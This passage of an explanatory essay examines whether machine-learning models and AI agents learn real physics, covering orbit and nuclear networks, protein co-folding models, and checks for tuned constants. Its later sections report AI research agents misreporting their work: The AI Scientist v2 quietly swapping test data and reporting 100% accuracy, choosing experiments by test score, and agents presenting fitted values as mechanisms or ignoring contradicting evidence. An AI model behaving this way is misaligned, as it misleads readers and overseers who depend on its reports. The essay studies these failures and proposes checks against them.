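This works partly because every star in these simulations has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. In the original experiment, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network limited to two positions couldn't predict the next one accurately. It would need at least one more position, and the bins would have to be removed.

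The researchers also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need two. Choosing by predictive accuracy would have led them to a longer memory, which gave smaller errors. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out noise that remains in a force calculated from two. As with the student's ten pendulum timings, the model that leaves out the correct physics predicts better under some conditions.

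*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. As Vafa and colleagues describe it, the network's design included Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to motion, so it had to learn only how the force depends on the masses and the distance. This approach is useful to someone who knows the laws of motion and wants to find a force, but it doesn't show that prediction alone leads to both the laws of motion and the force law.

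### Whether a failed transfer means the law is absent

A network could contain Newton's law and still fail Vafa's probe, because fine-tuning on 100 examples might not make use of it. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also gave three chatbot models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. All three models could state Newton's law if asked, but they didn't apply it to the unlabelled numbers.

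A network can also have the information needed to derive the law without having learned the law. Newton showed that a planet moving in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus must be subject to a force inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun. A network that represents the ellipse perfectly therefore has what it needs to work out how the force varies along the orbit. But the derivation took Newton some effort, and there's no reason to expect a network to do it during a short round of fine-tuning.

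Linear probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find a quantity that the network never uses. A probe recovered the force from the long-memory network with an R² of 0.9, though Liu and colleagues think that network predicted by fitting ellipses. Their evidence for the Newtonian network also comes from a linear probe, so it would be useful to run Vafa's fine-tuning test on that network.

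A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the law. It is much better evidence that people shouldn't rely on the network for questions it wasn't trained on, and they usually care whether it has learned the law because they want to use it for such questions.

A more direct test would be to give a simulated planet a sudden push halfway through its path. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should be accurate again as soon as it has two positions from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one, so its predictions should stay wrong for longer. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but describe this as speculation.

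### A nuclear model that physicists could interpret

Physicists have had more success looking inside a network that predicts the binding energy of an atomic nucleus, the energy needed to pull it apart into protons and neutrons. The network in *The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) receives only the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N.

Since the 1930s physicists have had a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A for the total number of particles, it is:

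E = aA − bA^(2/3) − cZ(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − d(N − Z)²/A + pairing

Each particle binds to its neighbours, which gives the leading term. Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, protons repel each other, and an unequal number of protons and neutrons costs energy. The pairing term is a small bonus for even numbers. Physicists fit the coefficients to data. For lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, typical textbook values give, in millions of electronvolts (MeV):

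3,286 − 642 − 800 − 216 + 1 = 1,629

The measured value is 1,636.

The network started with a random list of 1,024 numbers for each value of Z and each value of N, and training adjusted them. Richardson and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Along one direction, the values rose steadily with Z and N, so adding them gives A, which appears in the formula's leading term. With the next two directions included, the values formed one helix for the protons and another for the neutrons. The angles around the two helices encode N − Z, which also appears in the formula.

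They also split the network's output into components. The main text says that the largest component matches the liquid-drop formula. The supplement says more precisely that the largest is mostly the leading term, and that the sum of the two largest matches the formula, apart from the extra stability of nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons.

Such a match could be a coincidence, because a formula with five adjustable coefficients can resemble many smooth curves. The researchers therefore tested it by changing the network's internal values. Stretching the direction that encodes A made the leading term grow in proportion, and changing the radius of the helices changed the term for unequal numbers in proportion. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe provides, because it shows that the network uses these structures to make its predictions.

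Each of the smaller components also had a simple form, roughly a correction for the number of protons plus a separate one for the number of neutrons. The physicist Robert Jaffe had noticed this pattern as a student, and it appeared in a 1969 paper that people seem to have forgotten, according to Richardson and colleagues.

Anyone can test this pattern without a neural network. If a conventional formula is slightly wrong for some nucleus, a physicist can try to correct it using the formula's errors for neighbouring nuclei. Neighbours with the same Z or the same N share one of the two corrections, so they should help. Diagonal neighbours, which differ in both, should help much less, even if they are closer. The table shows the errors, in thousands of electronvolts (keV), when Richardson and colleagues tried this with WS4, the most accurate conventional model they knew of.

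| Neighbours used for the correction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 279 keV |
| Same Z or N, one step away | 175 keV |
| Same Z or N, two steps away | 186 keV |
| Diagonal, one step away in both | 277 keV |

The physicists used what they had learned from their earlier neural network to make a more careful version of the correction, which reduced the error to 115 keV without using the network. The network, which had also trained on other nuclear properties, had an error of 130 keV.

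This was easier than usual because the researchers had designed the network to be interpretable, and they recognised the liquid-drop formula because physicists had used it for almost a century. An unknown formula would have been harder to spot. The liquid-drop formula is also only an approximate description with fitted coefficients, so finding it inside a network falls far short of finding the theory of the strong force.

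These models are mainly used to make predictions for nuclei that nobody has measured, where there is less evidence that the models are accurate. With the improved correction, the error was 94 keV for nuclei with at least 20 of 24 possible neighbours measured, but 207 keV for those with ten or fewer. Still, a physicist who knows why the correction works can judge where it is likely to fail.

### Proteins that should have let go

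A predicted protein structure is correct if every atom is in the right place, however the program arrived at it. But people who design drugs also want to know what happens when something changes, such as an amino acid in the protein or an atom in the drug, so they have reason to care how the program makes its predictions.

Co-folding models predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a molecule that binds to the protein. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3. On a standard benchmark, it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the previous best model.

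In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models by disrupting the site where the ligand binds. One test protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's pocket help hold it there. The researchers tried three different ways of replacing all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, and ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay bound.

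| The eleven amino acids | Chance of staying bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All find the real binding position, with varying precision |
| Replaced with glycine, the smallest | 42% | All keep nearly the same position |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | All still favour the pocket, and two leave the ATP entirely inside it |
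| Replaced with amino acids of opposite character | 0% | All leave the ATP in the pocket |

The glycine test removes nearly everything that held the ATP but leaves the pocket open, and in the simulation the ATP still binds fairly often. A model that leaves the ATP there may therefore be right, so this test is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. If the simulations are right, the models clearly failed the other two tests. Some of the predicted structures also had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

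CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the tests on MEK1, a protein that wasn't. Three of the four models again kept the ligand in almost the same position after every change. The fourth had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

They also made the same three kinds of change to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. It kept the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. Some of those ligands might really have stayed, as ATP did in the glycine test, so this isn't a failure rate. But AlphaFold3's confidence scores were little help in spotting these cases. Among predictions with a score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the change, compared with 78% before.

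Masters and colleagues suggest that the answer stays the same because most of these models look up related proteins and known structures before making a prediction. Changing eleven amino acids out of about 300 hardly affects which relatives the models find, and much of the input therefore stays the same.

In another test, the researchers altered the ligand instead of the protein. They added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which made it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in its protein. In the simulations, the chance of staying bound fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, to 6% with two, and to zero with three. A model called Boltz-1 kept the glucose near its original position even with every methyl group added. Chai-1, another of the four, expelled it after the first one. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation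 glucose with one methyl group usually stayed bound, so Chai-1 was sensitive to the change without getting the physics right.

The simulations are models too, and in them ATP had only a 61% chance of staying in the unaltered protein, which it is known to bind. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) avoids this problem by using mutant proteins with measured structures. For single mutations that strongly deformed the protein, AlphaFold3 predicted a shape much like that of the normal protein. It did worse than a baseline that used only the small differences between repeated measurements of the normal protein.

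Models also have trouble with newer proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the training data ended, and concludes that the models largely memorise ligand positions from their training data.

Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, can also help chemists find molecules that bind to a target. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 matched or beat a computationally intensive physics-based calculation on one protein but did worse than basic docking software on another. It tended to do better when the molecules resembled those in its training data. The paper proposes a competing method, so its choice of test cases deserves some caution, but the result agrees with that of Škrinjar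 and colleagues.

The predictions can still be useful. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, chemists who searched for new ligands with structures from AlphaFold2, the previous version, found about as many as those who used measured structures, and the ligands were of similar quality. A chemist can use a good guess without knowing what produced it if the candidates will be tested in a laboratory. But someone who uses the same model to decide whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding is relying on the model to have learned the physics.

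Part of the problem may be the models' design, as it was with the orbits. *Boltz-1 as a force field* tested how well Boltz-1's architecture could learn the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which determines the forces between them. The architecture did poorly because of how it encodes the distances between atoms. Changing the encoding and making a few other simple modifications improved the results significantly.

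## Correct results with wrong explanations

A co-folding model returns a structure without explaining it, but a coding agent usually writes a report that explains its result. Sometimes the result is correct and the explanation is false. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studied 28 runs in which the explanation could be checked against the agent's own data, which either supported or contradicted it.

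### Muons and electrons in ice

Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave coding agents a simulation of a light sensor in glacial ice. Fast charged particles give off a faint flash of Cherenkov light as they cross the ice, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether they could distinguish a muon from an electron using the arrival times at one sensor.

A muon travels in a long straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light that reaches the sensor directly comes from only one short stretch of its track. Those photons arrive first and almost together. A few more arrive later, because the ice scatters some of the light and the muon knocks loose electrons that also emit light. An electron instead sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Eulig's reference measure is therefore the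 fraction of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At distances of 10 and 20 metres, this fraction is about twice as large for muons as for electrons.

Twenty of the runs used Claude Opus 4.6 and eight used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Eulig classified a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the result held when recomputed from the agent's own data, but the explanation contradicted those data or went beyond what they supported.

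| What the prompt added to the research question | Wrong mechanism, Claude | Wrong mechanism, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five compulsory steps, including a challenge to the agent's own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the reference measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two background claims, one of them false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The totals are 4 of 20 for Claude and 3 of 8 for Gemini, though an earlier abstract of Eulig's paper gave Gemini's as 4 of 8. The difference is presumably due to a run in which the agent reported near-complete separation at 10 metres, but a recomputation showed that its method did little better than chance. Eulig now classifies that run as an ordinary failure because the result was wrong as well as the explanation.

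With the five compulsory steps, Claude's agents seem to have stopped giving wrong explanations, but four of the five had also stopped using arrival times as their main measure. Three counted photons and one used a statistical classifier, and none of the four gave an explanation that could be wrong. Two of the five correctly described the muon's stragglers during their analysis, but neither chose the narrow time window that this explanation calls for.

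### A window that stretched

The three Claude agents that got the open question wrong all made the same mistake. They noticed that early light matters, but they defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, the fraction of light arriving in that window averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper front of light.

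The measure mostly tracked the number of photons. An electron event typically had 114 photons and a muon event 14, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one, which widens the range.

A toy example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the photons of both particles follow exactly the same pattern, in which 98% arrive evenly over 20 nanoseconds and 2% arrive 100 nanoseconds after the start. The chance that an event contains at least one latecomer is:

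114 photons: 1 − 0.98¹¹⁴ = 90%

14 photons: 1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 25%

When an event includes a late photon, the first quarter of the range is about 25 nanoseconds long and includes all the ordinary photons. Otherwise, it is at most 5 nanoseconds long and includes only about a quarter of them. Averaged over many events, the "early" fraction is 0.91 for the larger events and 0.44 for the smaller ones, although both have identical timing.

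At 25 metres, muons and electrons both leave only about four photons per event, and the agents' measure gave 0.51 for each. When Eulig recomputed the 10-metre events with a fixed one-nanosecond window, the order reversed, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The muon has the sharper front, so the agents' explanation was false even though their measure separated the particles at 10 metres.

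All three agents had noticed that the separation faded with distance, and they limited their claims to where the measure worked. These limits were honest and correct, but the agents kept the false explanation of why it worked.

Eulig's reference measure also depends partly on photon counts. It always counts the first photon, which matters more in a small event. Leaving that photon out would change 0.37 and 0.17 to roughly 0.32 and 0.16, so most of the gap would remain. But a larger event is also more likely to contain an unusually early photon, which starts the window sooner. At 25 metres, where the counts are similar, about 500 events of each kind gave 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference within one standard error. Eulig plausibly attributes this to the small number of photons. Somebody could test that by randomly discarding photons from the 10-metre electron events until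 their photon counts matched those of the muon events, then comparing the fractions again.

### Episode 19

The fourth Claude case, episode 19, came from the prompt with the two background claims. The first was that a muon's photons should have a wider spread of arrival times, which is true at 20 and 25 metres. The second was that more of an electron's light should come early, which is false. All five Claude agents that received this prompt rejected the false claim after looking at their data.

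The agent in episode 19 then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure. It wrote that the geometry of the muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons, so the two were nearly equal at the distance where the geometric account predicts the clearest difference. It also dismissed the one-nanosecond fraction because its direction supposedly wasn't reliable, but in its table muons were ahead at all three distances. (Eulig's main text counts three refuted claims, but the appendix explains only these two.)

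Eulig also tested the geometric account by removing the last 5% of photons to arrive in each event. The muon's average spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. If the whole track had produced the spread, removing so few photons should have reduced it much less.

Eulig concludes that evaluators should score three things separately: whether the result is correct, whether the explanation is correct over the range it claims to cover, and whether the agent admits its limits and revises its claims when the data contradict them. Only an agent that passes all three would qualify as a co-author, and the rest would remain tools. Judging by results alone is defensible when future cases resemble the tested ones, but a general claim about how muons produce light extends beyond the tested cases.

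The second and third scores are harder to separate than Eulig's scheme suggests. If honesty means revising a belief that one's own data contradict, then the agent in episode 19 also failed on honesty when it defended its measure. Eulig answers that an agent can be honest at one step and not at another. But the two steps weren't equally hard. The prompt told the agents to compute both quantities for both particles, so the table they had to produce exposed the planted falsehood, whereas nobody told the agent to compare its own explanation with that table.

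### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a way to make that comparison compulsory:

1. Extract the agent's explanation of why its measure separates the two particles.
2. Derive a prediction with a definite direction, such as "larger for electrons", for a nearby setting that the agent didn't use when it proposed the measure.
3. Find the data for that setting, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, have a human review the claim before anyone accepts it.

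One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, for example, argued that showers spread out an electron's light more than a muon's at every distance. Its own data fit the claim at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons, but contradicted it at 20 metres, where the spread was 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons.

The check flags four of the seven wrong explanations. It misses the three that use the stretching window, because those agents had limited their claims to short distances. Eulig caught them by recomputing the fraction with the fixed window, which requires already knowing the right measure.

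Together, the two checks flag all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this doesn't measure their detection rate. A wrong explanation can also pass. It can predict the right direction, and the new setting may not change whatever the explanation gets wrong, just as changing the rod length doesn't reveal the error in the tuned pendulum formula.

The check can also raise a false alarm. Another Gemini agent predicted a wider spread for muons than for electrons. The check flagged this because its run at 25 metres gave 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. When Eulig pooled all the runs at that distance, muons had the wider spread. Each run contained only 50 events, and 5 of the 26 runs at 25 metres reversed the order by chance. The agent's prediction at 25 metres was correct, but its explanation was poor, since the stragglers produce most of the spread.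 Running more events before scoring would reduce false alarms.

The study covers one simulation, with five Claude runs per prompt and one run per prompt for each Gemini model. Eulig did all the classifying alone. The study shows that agents can make this kind of mistake, but Eulig doesn't claim to have measured how often they do.

### Scoring explanations separately

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 26 research problems in six fields. Agents had up to four hours to run experiments and propose a mechanism for a puzzling observation. One score measured how well the mechanism predicted held-out data. Another was the share of 306 yes-or-no questions that the mechanism could answer, such as whether it explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

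| | Prediction | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

By prediction scores alone, the two models did about equally well and nearly matched the scientists. The abstract says that agents surpass human scientists at prediction, but no agent's average score in the results is higher than theirs. Experts who read the logs found that one agent had adjusted the strength of a connection between nerve cells until the output matched a target, then presented the fitted value as the mechanism. The cosmology agent had found α in much the same way, but it never claimed to have discovered anything about galaxies.

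The insight gap is harder to interpret than the prediction scores. The questions draw partly on what human scientists had already found, which favours the human solutions. But AI judges scored the answers, and the experts thought some of their verdicts were too generous to the agents. The judges could also use simulators to run experiments with a submitted mechanism. Without the simulators, they gave Claude Fable 5.1 an insight score of 22.7% instead of 42.4%, so almost half of its score depended on what the judges could work out from those experiments.

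In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents launch particles in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, which make it harder to recite physics they already know. Each agent then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. An agent passes if its program's error is below 10% and an AI judge, using a rubric written by humans, gives its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Of the eleven models tested, the one with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations.

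Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audited the public worlds to check whether the data could distinguish the true law from its rivals. In two worlds they couldn't, and all 15 accurate sets of predictions there came with a failing explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the data could. An agent can't be expected to identify a law that its data don't single out, although it could say that several laws fit. The audit also found a rubric that describes a force weakening slowly with distance, when the simulated force weakens quickly, so the judge could mark a correct explanation wrong.

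### Answers that ignore the data

An explanation can also be correct and still misstate where the answer came from. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* using 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They gave the same agent several versions of each data set, including one without the evidence for the correct answer and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

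In one case, researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked the agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Its answer received full marks on the benchmark.

Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict with well-known biology, though a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict it. On ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they often relied on what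 they already knew about the genes instead.

Reading an agent's log more carefully can't fully solve this problem. Zhang and Li point out that for any run, two agents could produce exactly the same log and answer but respond differently to reversed data. A grader who sees only that run has to give both agents the same score. The AI judges did worse than that. They had the original answer key, and nearly nine times in ten they preferred a run that ignored the reversed evidence to one that followed it. When told to grade the use of evidence instead, they preferred the better run more than 70% of the time.

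*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of more than 25,000 runs for failures of scientific reasoning. An agent gathered evidence but didn't use it in 68% of the logs, and revised a belief after a result refuted it in only 26%. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latter of which also labelled the logs. Unused evidence was most common in routine computing tasks (82%), which the agents often completed successfully, and least common in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Ignoring a result therefore probably did no harm in many of the logs that make up the 68%.

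A similar problem occurs with exam-style questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers for which frontier models received credit came from shortcuts, such as guessing or a numerical search, rather than a valid derivation. The shortcuts were much more common on harder questions.

### Papers that leave out how the result arose

Some AI systems write whole research papers, and readers see only the system's account of what it did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task of classifying strings of coloured shapes.

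Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Nobody can predict random errors, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. In three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. It had sometimes replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples of its own, and the finished papers didn't always mention this. A reader of a paper that left this out would credit the new method with a score that came from easier data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the system had trained on the test data.

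The systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each project and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never selected that experiment before the swap, but selected it 49% of the time afterwards. Picking the best of several test scores inflates the reported result, much as trying many programs against the same tests does.

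Luo and colleagues then asked another AI model to detect four kinds of flaw, with half of the examples for each kind containing the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match, so real flaws may be easier or harder to find. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code with any AI-written paper.

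## Checks that expose a fitted correction

A reviewer with a model's code and logs can question every number in it. Most of the checks are easy to try on the pendulum program, which multiplies the textbook period by 1.031 and passes all twenty of its tests at 40 degrees.

### Three checks on 1.031

The simplest check is to ask where the constant came from. A constant passes if it comes from a derivation, a separate measurement or a published value. The constant 1.031 fails because the agent found it by searching for a value that made the tests pass. If the agent had derived it from Newton's laws, the derivation would have included the angle of release, and the reviewer would have known to vary that angle.

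Asking where a number came from takes a few minutes, and it settled the matter of α in the cosmology code. But this check can miss a real value used in the wrong place, such as the Earth's 9.81 m/s² in a simulation of the Moon. It can also let through a correction with a plausible but wrong explanation, as Newton had for both of his corrections to the speed of sound. And nobody can answer the question for the millions of weights in a neural network.

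The reviewer can also set the constant to a neutral value, which is 1 for a multiplier and 0 for an added term. All twenty tests then fail by 3%. As with α, this shows only that the program needs the constant. The pattern in the errors is more informative. The lengths in the suite vary a hundredfold and the error is 3% for all of them, so whatever is missing doesn't depend on length. At other angles the errors without the constant are:

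10 degrees: −0.2%

20 degrees: −0.8%

40 degrees: −3.0%

Each time the angle doubles, the error roughly quadruples. This gives a reviewer good reason to check the equation of motion for a missing term that grows with the square of the angle.

This check requires one rerun per constant. Nguyen proposes automating it by setting each tuned coefficient to a boundary value before the agent can commit the code, but hasn't tested the idea. The check can mislead when two tuned terms cancel each other, because removing either one breaks the tests and so both look necessary.

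The third and last check is to refit the constant under different conditions and see whether it changes. The table also includes the version of the program that tuned g and left the multiplier at 1.

| Angle of release | Refitted multiplier | Refitted g (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 9.77 |
| 40° | 1.031 | 9.22 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 7.04 |

Gravity doesn't weaken when a pendulum's weight is pulled further to one side. If the fitted value of g falls as the swings get wider, it is therefore acting as a correction for an error in the model, even though g is a real physical quantity.

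With noisy data, the conditions have to be far apart. Suppose a student makes ten timings of a one-metre pendulum at each angle, with a stopwatch error of 0.1 seconds. Each refitted multiplier is uncertain by about 0.016. The multipliers at 10 and 40 degrees differ by 0.029, which is only 1.3 times the uncertainty in that difference and could easily be due to chance. The multipliers at 10 and 90 degrees differ by 0.178, or eight times the uncertainty.

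The check works only if somebody varies the right condition, because refitting at twenty different lengths would return 1.031 every time. Drift also doesn't prove that a number is a fudge. The γ in Laplace's formula for sound differs between air and argon, but his theory accounts for the difference. Drift counts against a number when the model treats it as a constant. Most of the work is in getting reference answers for each new condition, which takes little effort when the oracle is a program and can take much more when it is an experiment.

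### Units, symmetries and conservation laws

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. The period of a pendulum is a time, and the only way to make a time out of a length and the strength of gravity is √(L/g). The mass can't enter, because nothing else in the problem has units that would cancel it. The period must therefore be √(L/g) multiplied by a number without units. The tuned program has this form, so it passes this check. Most tuned multipliers, including α, pass for the same reason. But the number can depend only on the angle, because the angle is the only remaining quantity and has no units.

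A symmetry check tests whether the output stays the same under a change that should not affect it. For example, a pendulum released from the left must have the same period as one released from the right, and the tuned program passes this check too.

Conservation of energy is a harder test, if the program returns enough to calculate the energy. Suppose it also gives the weight's speed at the bottom of the swing, by stretching the textbook sine wave to the tuned period. A weight of one kilogram on a one-metre rod, released at 40 degrees, gives up this much energy on the way down:

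9.81 × (1 − cos 40°) = 2.30 joules

The program's speed at the bottom is 2.12 metres per second, which corresponds to:

½ × 2.12² = 2.25 joules

The model has no friction, yet about 2% of its energy has disappeared. Checking energy conservation exposes the fault even at the angle where the period is right, and it needs no outside source of correct answers. The check works because the agent tuned the constant to match the period, not the speed.

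The reviewer has to calculate the pendulum's energy from the exact formula. A program that perfectly solves the textbook small-angle equation conserves a different quantity, with θ²/2 in place of 1 − cos θ, and would pass a check that used that quantity.

### Intermediate values and held-out regimes

Averages can hide large errors, so it helps to compare programs before averaging as well as after. In the toy calculation of how the wiggles fade, the program with α = 0.64 gives the right average over all angles. Before averaging, its damping factor is 0.801 in every direction, which is 12% too low across the line of sight and 39% too high along it.

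This comparison requires an oracle whose internal values are accessible. Two correct programs may also compute the same result in different ways, in which case their intermediate values won't match. The comparison also can't reveal an error that both programs share.

For a fitted model, the corresponding precaution is to hold out a whole regime instead of random points. A single multiplier fitted to timings at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees has a best value of about 1.015. Its error is at most 1.6% on new timings at those angles, but 14% at 90 degrees. A model with an added θ² term fits the same timings and is only about 2% off at 90 degrees, so the held-out regime also shows which of the two imperfect models is better.

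Another check is to leave a whole regime out of the training data and test the model on it, as in the experiment that removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. Most of the effort goes into training new networks. The check can't be used for a regime that has no data. If a modeller keeps adjusting the model until it does well on the held-out regime, that regime has effectively become part of the training data.

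### Relations between outputs

Sometimes people know how two answers should be related even though nobody knows the right answer for any input. In 1998 the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed using such relations to test programs, an approach they called metamorphic testing. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for 0.3 and for π − 0.3, whatever that result is.

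The tuned pendulum program satisfies the relation between length and period. But a pendulum released at 60 degrees should have a longer period than the same one released at 40, and the program returns 2.068 seconds for both. A reviewer can make this check knowing only that wider swings take longer, without knowing how much longer.

The check requires two runs and some knowledge of the field. It misses errors that affect both outputs in the same way. In cosmology, if structure had stopped growing, galaxies would have no motions of their own to distort the map, so a power spectrum based on redshifts would have to match one based on true positions. A program that used the same wrong α in both calculations would still pass the check. Nguyen's program may have had this flaw, because setting α to 0 also changed its results for true positions.

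### Problems with a known solution

Programs that solve equations step by step allow another kind of test, in which somebody invents the answer first. Engineers call it the method of manufactured solutions, and Patrick Roache did much to establish it. For a simulated pendulum on a one-metre rod, it goes like this:

1. Choose a motion, such as θ = 0.698 × cos(2t), which starts at 40 degrees.
2. Work out what extra push s(t) would make this motion satisfy θ″ = −9.81 sin θ + s(t).
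3. Add the push to the program and run it.
4. Compare the output with the chosen motion.
5. Halve the time step, and check that the error shrinks as fast as it should for that numerical method.

At the start, the chosen motion has an acceleration of −2.79 and gravity supplies −6.31, so the push must be 3.51 (the last digits differ because of rounding). A program that replaced sin θ with θ would calculate −6.85 + 3.51 = −3.34, which is almost 20% too large in magnitude from the first step.

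No real pendulum moves like this, but the test checks only whether the program solves its own equation. It can't detect a wrong equation, so a program that leaves out air resistance passes. The tester needs the source code to add the push. The tuned program contains only a formula for the period, so it has no equation of motion to add the push to.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to compare these checks in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. If a procedure would have found agreement whether or not the claim was true, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

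The twenty pendulums at 40 degrees are an example, because the agent was going to search until they passed. Suppose the reviewer instead picks a new angle at random between 0 and 90 degrees. With a tolerance of 1%, the constant passes only in a band about 13 degrees wide, so testing one random angle has roughly an 86% chance of exposing it, and testing two has a 98% chance.

A test is severe only with respect to a particular error. Testing at a random angle is a severe check for a missing dependence on angle, but useless for detecting a missing dependence on air pressure. The table ranks the checks, most severe first, by how well they distinguish a tuned constant from a legitimate term.

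| Check | Would a tuned constant fail? | Would a legitimate term pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the source | Almost always, if somebody verifies the answer | Yes, unless nobody has explained it yet |
| Relation between outputs | Yes, if the relation involves what the model neglects | Yes |
| Refit, or hold out a regime | Yes, if the conditions vary widely in the right respect | Usually |
| Conservation law | Often, if the program returns enough to calculate it | Yes, within numerical error |
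| Intermediate values | Often, if the oracle exposes them | Yes, if both programs take the same route |
| Manufactured solution | Only if the constant is inside the solver | Yes |
| Neutral value | Yes | No |
| Units | Rarely | Yes |

Setting the term to its neutral value ranks low because the test results get worse whether or not the term is legitimate. The order would change for other faults and other kinds of model. Checking units is the best way to catch a program that mixes feet and metres. For a neural network, holding out a regime ranks first because the question about sources has no answer.

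### The Judge Agent

Researchers have begun to automate such checks. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a request into a precise specification, another writes and runs the code, and a third, the Judge, reviews both. Before the run, the Judge checks the units, the starting and boundary conditions, and whether the equations have a single stable solution. Afterwards, it checks whether the results obey conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits.

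In one example, the code reconstructs an image from a simulated CT scan. Without the Judge, the code assumed the scanner had turned 360 degrees when it had turned 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 violations of the rule that density can't be negative.

Yang counts a result as a silent failure if it looks right but falls outside the tolerance around an expert's answer. Of 134 cases, 56 (42%) were silent failures without the Judge, 8 with only the checks before the run, and 2 (1.5%) with all the checks.

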